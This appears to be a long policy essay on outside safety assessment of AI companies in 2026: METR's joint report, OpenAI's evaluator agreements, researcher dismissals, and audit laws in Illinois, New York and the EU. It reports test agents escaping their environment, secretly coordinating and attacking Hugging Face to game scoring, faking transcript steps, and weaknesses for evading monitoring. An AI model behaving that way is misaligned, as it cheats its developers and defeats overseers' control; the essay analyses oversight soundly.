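The deadline for withdrawing came late enough that a company could apparently read METR's verdict on it before deciding whether to stay, since METR prepared the private reports before the companies approved any disclosures. METR's usual confidentiality rules would have made a withdrawal easy to hide, because they cover even the name of a developer that shares an unreleased model, according to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). In its summary of the joint report, METR does not disclose whether any company withdrew.

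Silent exits can mislead the public. Suppose an assessor gives ten companies risk scores from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most dangerous (this example does not describe what happened in the pilot). Seven companies score between 2 and 4, and the other three score 8, 9 and 10 and leave silently. The assessor then publishes a report on the remaining seven, whose average score is 3 and worst score is 4. For all ten companies, the average is 4.8 and the worst score is 10. Every number in the report is correct, but a reader who assumes the seven companies are the whole field will think the field is much safer than it is.

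Publishing just the number of departures would help. A reader who knew that three of the ten had left could work out that the true average was between 2.1 (if all three had scored 0) and 5.1 (if all three had scored 10), and would probably suspect it was near the top of that range. Naming the companies that left would help even more, because leaving would then look like an admission of a bad result, and companies with decent results would stay to avoid suspicion. Companies that can leave silently don't face this pressure, because outsiders never learn that they took part.

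Any such bias would affect the reassuring half of METR's conclusion more than the alarming half. The finding that agents at the four named companies could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment would hold even if other companies had left. But the finding that agents could not have made a rogue deployment highly robust covers only the companies METR assessed and shouldn't be extended to the whole industry.

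### Why METR offered the exit

METR acknowledged that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and it cited the silent exit as one way this had shaped the pilot.

The case for the exit depends on what the companies would have done without it. If the three worst companies in the example would never have joined an assessment that they couldn't leave quietly, the public would have seen the same seven scores either way. The exit would also have done some good, because those three would have received a private report on their problems. But if they would have joined anyway, the exit kept the three most important results from the public. METR was asking competitors to accept an untried process, so it's plausible that at least one of the four would have refused stricter terms. That argument is weaker for later rounds, now that the companies know what the process involves.

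Good relations also affected smaller decisions. METR set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. A careful author might well cut such claims anyway, but METR mentions cutting only unflattering ones, and cutting only criticism would tilt the report in the companies' favour.

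METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. This probably made it easier for four competitors to take part together, but the report is therefore little help in judging whether Anthropic has the lead that its promise to delay depends on. A customer or regulator also cannot easily use it to find the company with the most work to do.

METR stands by its conclusions despite these pressures and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. That was probably true in early 2026, but by October AI companies were presenting outside evaluators as a way to develop AI safely without slowing down, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI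 safety push*. A company that argues this publicly has more to lose from a dispute with its evaluator, although it can still look for a less critical one.

### Assessing a company instead of a model

Outside assessors have usually tested one model at a time, shortly before its release. But a company may use a model internally long before then. If a company finished a model in February, used it to work on its own code, and released it in June, a test in late May would come months after the model could have started doing damage. A model that the company never released would not be tested at all.

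METR had made a similar argument in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. It wanted companies to provide assurance about their non-public models too, by publishing their policies for managing the risks and strengthening whistleblower protections. It did not ask them to reveal everything, since openness can sometimes weaken security.

Assessing the whole company also captures facts that a test of the model would miss. How much harm an agent can do depends on which systems it can reach, who watches it and how quickly someone could stop it, so two companies running equally capable models could face very different risks. METR says the breadth of the joint assessment and its deep access let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects had needed.

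Another advantage of a fixed timetable is that the company's launch schedule no longer determines when outsiders can conduct a review. If METR asked the same questions every six months, it could see whether safeguards were keeping pace with the models. Regular reviews suit ongoing duties better than testing at each release.

But periodic reports go out of date quickly. METR's access window closed on March 16, and the report came out about nine weeks later. By then, METR already expected agents to become capable of substantially more robust rogue deployments in the coming months. A test before release also has the advantage of coming while the company can still decide to hold the model back. The joint report was not tied to a release decision, and METR had no power to penalize a bad result. The two kinds of assessment therefore complement each other, and METR has continued with both. It tested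 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

Neither kind is a compliance review. Cotra argues that most company statements about loss of control are too vague to verify or disprove, so outsiders should focus on producing better evidence about the risk. That is a reasonable priority for a young science, but it leaves more precise promises unchecked, such as promises to run certain tests before release.

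### Whether there will be a second round

In May METR said it tentatively planned to run a similar process in late 2026. By December 5 it had apparently neither published a second joint report nor announced a firm date for one. Its home page featured newer work, including the study of AI research at Anthropic, but no second joint assessment. Its list of updates, which runs to November 5, doesn't include one either, but this is weak evidence because the list also leaves out the first joint report.

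METR could be conducting a second round privately. If it again took about nine weeks to publish, an assessment that ended in December would not appear until February 2027. METR said in August that its new funding would pay for risk assessments, among other projects, so money is unlikely to be an obstacle. Agreeing on terms with developers may be harder. Reuters reported that METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

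METR has not described any agreement that obliges the four companies to take part again. However, the first report named them, so it would be harder for one to drop out unnoticed. If a second report covered only three, readers would notice which company was missing, but they could not tell whether it had declined the invitation or left after reading its results.

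## Outside assessors at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. While its own investigation was still running, OpenAI let outsiders examine what had happened. In September it promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, and in November it signed agreements with four assessors. By early December, one of them was publicly complaining about its access.

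### The Hugging Face investigation

The agents were supposed to work separately, each on its own hacking exercise. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had mistakenly been given impossible exercises. The agents attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could cheat on it.

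Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, did the outside investigation. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions the models had, how they reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they were doing. Six of the questions closely resembled ones METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the exercise itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

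OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, June 26 to July 13. But agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. The investigators could not look into either, nor could they assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. As a result, they could describe one attack in detail but could not determine whether it was part of a pattern or whether OpenAI had responded well.

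The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and thought), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection was good for studying the intruders but poor for working out how many other agents were involved. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built the dataset, and OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August to clear this up and run more experiments. Their second draft still listed gaps, so OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This set overlapped with the first.

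The extra transcripts corrected some basic misunderstandings. For example, the investigators had thought that a word that kept appearing in the messages referred to a project phase. On the third visit they learned that it named an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work.

With the fuller data they could also check that OpenAI had not left much out. They picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. The check was not fully independent, because OpenAI had also supplied the copy of the board, but it would have been hard to pass if OpenAI had held back a large batch of transcripts.

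OpenAI deserves credit for the second and third invitations, since the original plan didn't require them. But this also means the quality of the investigation depended on OpenAI's goodwill. If OpenAI had stopped after two days, METR would have had to either publish what it could learn from a fifth of the transcripts or publish nothing.

METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. It needed them because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read in six days. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, did most of the reading. METR caught these reading agents making errors and describing the attackers' conduct too charitably. It found no case of lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed one. Ideally, an outside investigator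 would not need the company's own model to read the evidence, especially a model that took part in the incident.

### What the investigators could publish

OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved. The two tried to agree on wording to mark such cuts, and METR stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

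In a footnote, METR disclosed that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this, and their worry was reasonable, because the public would be worse off if one report ended all future investigations. But readers cannot tell which sentences would otherwise have been harsher. The investigators were also worried about how the whole industry would react, not just OpenAI, so having a second customer would not have freed METR from this pressure.

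OpenAI published its own account, the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which drew on METR's and Redwood's work and on advice from the security company CrowdStrike. METR did not see that account before publication and was not asked to confirm its contents, so readers should not take METR's report as an endorsement of OpenAI's.

A second review overlapped with this one and had tighter rules. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents internally. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers saw internal code and documentation and spoke to some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site and lent them computers that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses that agents could have used to avoid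 monitoring or get around security restrictions.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary was made public in October, which was all that METR and Redwood had agreed to publish. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose any redactions. They had been able to do so in some earlier work and said they expected more openness in future.

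OpenAI told the reviewers that it had since fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it uses. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. OpenAI may well have made them, since it had a detailed list of the weaknesses and an obvious interest in fixing them. But the reviewers had assessed the system as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked. By October the public had only OpenAI's word about the new system, because the outside assessment covered the old one. A short follow-up review would have helped a good deal.

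### Altman's pledge and the November agreements

On September 12, the day Anthropic's chief executive called for embedded evaluators across the industry, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would adopt the practice. Independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to its internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

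The agreements came on November 16. OpenAI chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme against the people who develop and use them. Transluce investigates how AI systems behave and builds tools for doing so. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer. The table draws mainly on thezvi's collection of long quotations from the announcements. A dash marks a term that neither those quotations nor Boise State Public Radio's report gives.

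| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four months, with a team of six | – | Six weeks; both sides intend about eight more in early 2027 | – |
| Scope | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The inner workings of models during training |
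| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can ask for others | – | Researchers who can provide context | – |
| Payment | – | None, under METR's own policy, though it accepts free use of models | – | – |
| Publication | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, and Apollo may explain how this affects its conclusions | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | The same, but no results about models that OpenAI uses only internally | General lessons; the main readers are OpenAI's researchers |

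Payment is the least clear of these terms. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm that summarised OpenAI's general approach to outside testing, says that OpenAI pays assessors in money or subsidised computing and never ties payment to a favourable result. That rules out the most direct kind of influence, but leaves open whether Apollo or Transluce could easily afford to lose OpenAI as a client.

Unlike the other three, Goodfire will have its researchers help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, which thezvi thought looked a lot like contract work. This may make OpenAI's models safer, but helping to fix a system is a different job from telling the public whether it works. Thezvi also passed on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence.

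The terms for Apollo are the most detailed. Its team can examine relevant code and data, reinforcement learning records that include the models' reasoning and rewards, and intermediate versions of models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. This access covers only agreed claims, particular models and set periods. OpenAI may withhold material if providing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose its intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unflattering. The limit on redactions gives Apollo better terms than METR and Redwood had in their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring.

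### What Apollo may do with what employees say

Apollo cannot publish information it learned by talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes, and that the team noticed only a month later. Apollo could look for the episode in the training records and publish what it found. If the records didn't show when the team noticed, Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the date. Apollo could publish the date if OpenAI confirmed it. Otherwise, Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm it and that Apollo therefore couldn't say how quickly the company caught the problem.

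There are good reasons for the rule. Engineers misremember things and repeat rumours, and OpenAI could fairly object to a public report built on a remark made over lunch. A formal attestation puts the company on record, so it would face consequences if the statement turned out to be false. Refusing to give one is also more awkward when the refusal can be reported.

The drawback is that employees are most useful to an assessor for what no record contains, such as which test the team didn't trust or which warning a manager dismissed. Because Apollo can't confirm these things from documents, it needs OpenAI's agreement to publish them. A refusal puts more pressure on OpenAI if Apollo may describe specifically what it asked. OpenAI would be embarrassed if Apollo reported that it declined to confirm when it had discovered a named problem, but not if Apollo reported only that it declined three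 attestations.

OpenAI also selects the employees with whom Apollo may discuss confidential matters, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Formal conversations must go on record, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). An employee would therefore be unable to raise a concern about OpenAI with Apollo without the company knowing.

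### Whether this is employee-like access

Altman's phrase has no agreed meaning, and employees at a large company can't all see everything. Even METR's staff at Anthropic, who have broader access than any outside assessor at OpenAI, cannot see customer data. A reasonable test is whether an assessor can do roughly what a safety researcher at OpenAI can do, such as follow a clue from one project to another, ask a colleague about it and read what people wrote at the time.

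The November agreements fail this test. None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work with each other, according to Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale. Von Arx also told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. That fits OpenAI's descriptions of the four engagements, which promise conversations with researchers to Apollo and Transluce but do not list them for METR. (Goodfire's team will presumably talk to the researchers it is helping.)

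The assessors' criticisms of the pilot are especially credible because they have reason to be polite about OpenAI, their host. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Transluce said that its pilot did not offer employee-level or employee-like access. Apollo said that the terms of its pilot fell below its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation, though it also called the pilot an ambitious first step.

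Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job." Korbak called Altman's September post "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni, dismissed at the same time, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised the access in public, and said nobody had a good answer.

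Korbak's distinction matters in practice. The Hugging Face investigators also started with a specific job, and they got their best evidence by asking for data that nobody had thought to provide. An assessor limited to one training run can ask for such data about that run but must stop when the evidence leads outside it.

Nathan Calvin thought METR's engagement looked extremely narrow because it covers misbehaviour in a single run. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. But Calvin also considered the four collaborations reasonable in themselves, and good if they lead to broader ones. That seems the fairest judgment. The collaborations aren't what Altman announced, but having four teams work on training records and internal tests is a real advance. Within the chosen run, METR sets its own priorities and can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors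 missed. For GPT-5, by contrast, OpenAI had mostly asked outsiders to test what the model could do and whether it would deceive people.

OpenAI does not accept that it has retreated. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for the safety claims under review. A spokesperson said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list. OpenAI called the agreements a first phase and said more embedded engagements would follow, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI linked the agreements to its commitments under a White House accord and, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's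 pledge.

Phasing in access is sensible, and Anthropic also starts new evaluators on restricted terms. But OpenAI has not said what the later phases will include or when they will start, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is working toward employee-like access or has settled for less.

### The dispute with Apollo

Less than three weeks after the announcement, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was not giving its assessors the access it had promised. Meinke wrote that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training." That part was reinforcement learning.

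Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access, and called it disappointing to see an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae notes that neither side identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused.

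The two accounts may describe the same facts. OpenAI planned Apollo's assessment in two stages, and Chen spoke of initial access, so OpenAI may regard one run as the place to start. But Apollo has to assess four claims:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls;
- demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
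- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Records from a single run are good evidence about the first claim for that run, but they can't settle the third, which depends on what models did after training, when OpenAI's staff used them. Unless Apollo gets wider access within the four months, it will have to leave some of its questions unanswered. Researchers at Nightingale predicted in a memo that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

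An inconclusive report would still be better than false reassurance, and Apollo's agreement allows for one by letting Apollo publish which questions it could not assess and why. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the pilot. Because Meinke spoke up in December, readers of the eventual reports will know to check how much of OpenAI they cover. The public learned about the restrictions on METR and Redwood's summer review only after the work was over.

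### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and a third safety researcher, Jasmine Wang. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

OpenAI said that the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described in public. They denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns, and said that OpenAI does not dismiss people for that. They declined to give details because OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private.

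The researchers give a different account. Korbak was told, but not in writing, that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said the reason given in the exit call was that OpenAI had lost trust because of too much talk with outside safety organisations. Balesni denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

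In an open letter, the three said that they had stayed within their mandate and that board members and senior executives had known about their contacts with outsiders. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they also denied leaking a story about OpenAI's new model designs to The Information, a technology news site. They asked the company not to use the dismissals as an excuse to abandon outside auditors. OpenAI replied that it agreed with their recommendations and was finalising contracts with assessors, and five weeks later it announced four assessors. Korbak and Balesni had feared that OpenAI might pull back from METR, but it did not.

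Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the dismissals, since OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers say they have not seen it. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds, its employees would have reason to be careful with later assessors, because they know that three colleagues who dealt with outside safety groups lost their jobs and say they don't know exactly which conversations crossed the line.

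The approved list could help a little, because an employee on it who speaks to Apollo in a recorded meeting can prove that the company allowed the conversation. But the same record gives the employee a reason to avoid saying anything a manager would dislike, and it doesn't help an engineer who knows something important but isn't on the list.

### Promises, and conduct over years

Apollo and METR will study how models behave, Goodfire how they work inside, and Transluce how good OpenAI's tests are. None of the four engagements is a compliance review, which thezvi considers an embedded evaluator's primary job.

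OpenAI promises in its safety framework to test covered models before deployment, but that promise means little if the tests are bad. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its team will examine how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded). If a second stage goes ahead in 2027, Transluce would also learn how test results inform decisions to release a model, which is the closest this work would come to checking whether OpenAI acts on its findings.

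METR might come across evidence about another promise. In August OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for safety reasons. If METR is now assessing that run, it might learn from the saved versions of the model and the monitoring records when training started and which safeguards were in place by then. METR could then confirm or correct OpenAI's account of the delay, but only if the two agreed that the assessment would cover this.

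The length of each visit limits what it can show. Suppose OpenAI let a safeguard lapse for two weeks at some point in a year. If the timing were unrelated to the assessors' visits, a six-week visit would overlap with the lapse about 15% of the time, and a four-month visit about 37% of the time. The real odds might be lower, because a company knows in advance when assessors will visit.

Records can make up for much of this. METR's investigators arrived more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and still recovered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. With good logs, an assessor can examine months when nobody was watching, but someone must have kept those logs and they must be accurate. In that investigation, about 7% of the transcripts contained steps that the agents had faked. The fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, and it could not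 rule out more convincing ones. Logs also cannot show what OpenAI will do after the assessors leave.

Verifying a promise meant to last years depends heavily on whether the assessors come back. OpenAI and Transluce have only declared an intention to continue. METR's second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, has preliminary agreement but no settled scope. OpenAI could end up with fewer outside assessors without canceling anything, because a pilot expires on its own and a company can always say that the next phase is still under discussion.

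Infobae found no date for Apollo's final report, but if it comes near the end of the four months, OpenAI will be deciding whether to invite Apollo back at about the same time. Apollo's assessors would know this as they wrote, and would face a more direct version of the pressure that METR described in August, because Apollo's own next engagement would be at stake.

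## Laws and accords that call for outside audits

Apollo and METR work inside AI companies by invitation, which a company can decline to renew. A law could take that choice away, but so far only Illinois has done so. It will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, though the developer picks the auditor. New York lawmakers considered a similar duty and dropped it. The European Union expects outside testing but allows exceptions, and the White House has settled for a voluntary promise.

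### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) in July 2026, after the Senate passed it 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Most of the law resembles earlier ones in California and New York, but of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The audit duty applies to "large frontier developers". The law, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The revenue test exempts small companies, but it could also exempt a well-funded laboratory that has trained a frontier model and not yet sold much.

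From January 1, 2028, each large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its models internally. From the same date, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, the company must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the section of the Act that contains these duties.

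That section requires developers to publish a report with each new model and to justify any material change to the framework. It also forbids misleading statements about catastrophic risk and limits what developers may redact. An auditor reviewing compliance could therefore check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether it told the truth about them.

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough power. These terms leave room for judgement. For example, an evaluation that finished three days late, like the one Anthropic disclosed after its first year under its own policy, would probably not count as a material deviation.

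The audit does not assess whether the framework is adequate. The Act tells developers which subjects to address but sets no minimum level of protection. An auditor should report a deviation if a company promises to keep model weights safe from foreign intelligence services and fails, but a company that promises only "appropriate" security could pass with much weaker controls. A developer that expects a strict audit therefore has a reason to write a vague framework.

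### Who audits, and who reads the result

The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

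These rules exclude an auditor that owns shares in its client. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the rules exclude an auditor that earns large fees from the same developer for other work, or one that accepts free use of the developer's models, as METR does. The Act has no waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, although each report must disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who worked on it.

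Qualified auditors may be scarce. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence. This scarcity could strengthen an auditor's position, because a developer that dismissed one might struggle to find another. But only a few companies will need these audits, so an auditor that lost a client could not easily replace it.

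Developers must give auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish under the Act. Developers may require auditors to read documents on the premises and restrict note-taking and copying. The Act does not expressly give auditors a right to interview staff or run their own tests. A cooperative company would probably allow both, but an auditor at a reluctant one would have to argue that the duty to provide materials includes interviews.

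The auditor first gives the report to the developer. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

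The same redactions apply if the regulators ask to see more, which is a serious weakness. Illinois officials could be in the same position as the British parliamentary committee that asked Anthropic for METR's full report, but with an audit that their own law required. However, the Illinois General Assembly exempted any unredacted report that regulators hold from freedom-of-information requests, so it presumably expected them to obtain one sometimes, perhaps through a lawsuit.

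Only the attorney general can sue over violations. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company violates the Act if it fails to comply with its own framework. A bad audit is not itself a violation, but its findings could supply most of the attorney general's case. Even for the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is only 0.2% of annual revenue, and no company would delay an important model to avoid a fine of that size. Bad publicity and the prospect of a lawsuit are likely to matter more.

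### The audit New York dropped

The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have given New York a stricter audit earlier. The bill, which Assembly member Alex Bores introduced that March, would have required an audit every year from the date the law took effect. The attorney general could have read the unredacted report on request.

Bores's bill would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Because the auditor would have had to check compliance with the section containing that ban, it would have had to consider whether the company's safeguards were good enough. Companies would also have had to write their safety protocols in enough detail for a third party to tell readily whether they had followed them, which would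 have ruled out the vague frameworks that Illinois permits. A first violation could have cost a developer up to 5% of what it had spent on computing power to train its frontier models.

Opponents objected to the audits in particular. In a coalition letter, R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, they argued that such requirements would slow innovation and create barriers to entry, burdening new developers most. The bill covered only developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Compliance costs usually burden smaller companies more, but an annual audit would probably cost a developer covered by the bill far less than training its next model.

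New York lawmakers removed the audit requirement from the state's AI safety bill in an amendment before Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the final text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 in exchange for changes that brought it close to California's law and removed the ban on unreasonably risky models.

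The final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. A large developer's framework must describe in detail how the company handles "using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risks" and to assess the effectiveness of its safeguards. When the company releases a new model, it must also summarise how far third-party evaluators were involved. A developer could apparently meet this second requirement by reporting that they were hardly involved.

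California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, likewise requires large developers to describe their use of third parties, but Latham & Watkins confirms that neither state requires an audit. California's policy working group had recommended third-party audits, but the final law there also left out the requirement, according to MultiState.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, criticizes New York for leaving outside assessment almost entirely to the developer's discretion. That is largely right, but the law does require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, the same rule that Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes for California. If a company's framework promises outside testing before every release, skipping the test would break the law. The company could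 delete the promise first, but in New York it would have to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. That is better than a silent change, but it would not have stopped any of Anthropic's rewrites.

In May 2026, New York state senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a bill to put audits back. The text reproduced in Smith Moses' *Require Outside AI Audits* improves on the Illinois law in several ways:

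- The auditor, rather than the developer, would publish the summary, within 60 days of finishing the report.
- Regulators could read the unredacted report.
- The auditor would have to check whether the company's redactions were lawful and whether its public statements matched the findings.
- From 2029, developers could hire only auditors accredited by the state, which could also bar an auditor's staff from taking jobs at developers for a time.

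Gounardes argues that the attorney general may lack the resources to investigate every company, and that developers have a reason to cut corners if they think their rivals are doing so. Smith Moses, a service that tracks New York legislation, lists the bill as still in committee.

### Europe's code and the Commission's own inspectors

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice or by other means. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

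The Code expects independent outsiders to take part in evaluating models that pose "systemic risk", with two exceptions. A developer may do without an external evaluator if its model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the full assessment, or if it looked early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges whether the risk is acceptable.

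Both exceptions have a sensible purpose. Testing every minor update from scratch would waste scarce experts' time, and a developer can't hire experts when none are available. But the developer is the first to judge whether either exception applies, and the shortage that Latham & Watkins expect in Illinois would make the second easy to invoke.

After release, a developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to the most advanced versions of its model, including versions with few safety restrictions, unless it can rely on a similarly safe model. It must publish its criteria for choosing them. It also promises not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and publish responsibly, and its disclosure rules must normally let them publish within 30 business days. Illinois gives its auditors less protection, since they may have to sign any confidentiality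 terms the developer can justify.

These evaluators examine models, while the company itself must check at least once a year whether it has followed its safety framework. The Commission's AI Office does receive the unredacted framework, so European regulators know exactly what the company has promised.

The Commission can also evaluate models itself, and in March 2026 it published draft rules for doing so. Uuk (2026) describes them in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. Under the draft, the Commission could demand access to model weights, the computers that run the model, and everything the company's employees can see. It could also order the company to switch off any logging that might reveal what the evaluators were testing.

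That is roughly the employee-like access Altman promised, except that a company could not refuse it. The Commission would choose the outside experts, and the developer would have no contract with them that it could cancel. If the Commission found a serious risk, it could keep a model off the European market while it investigated, which would cost a large developer far more than an Illinois fine.

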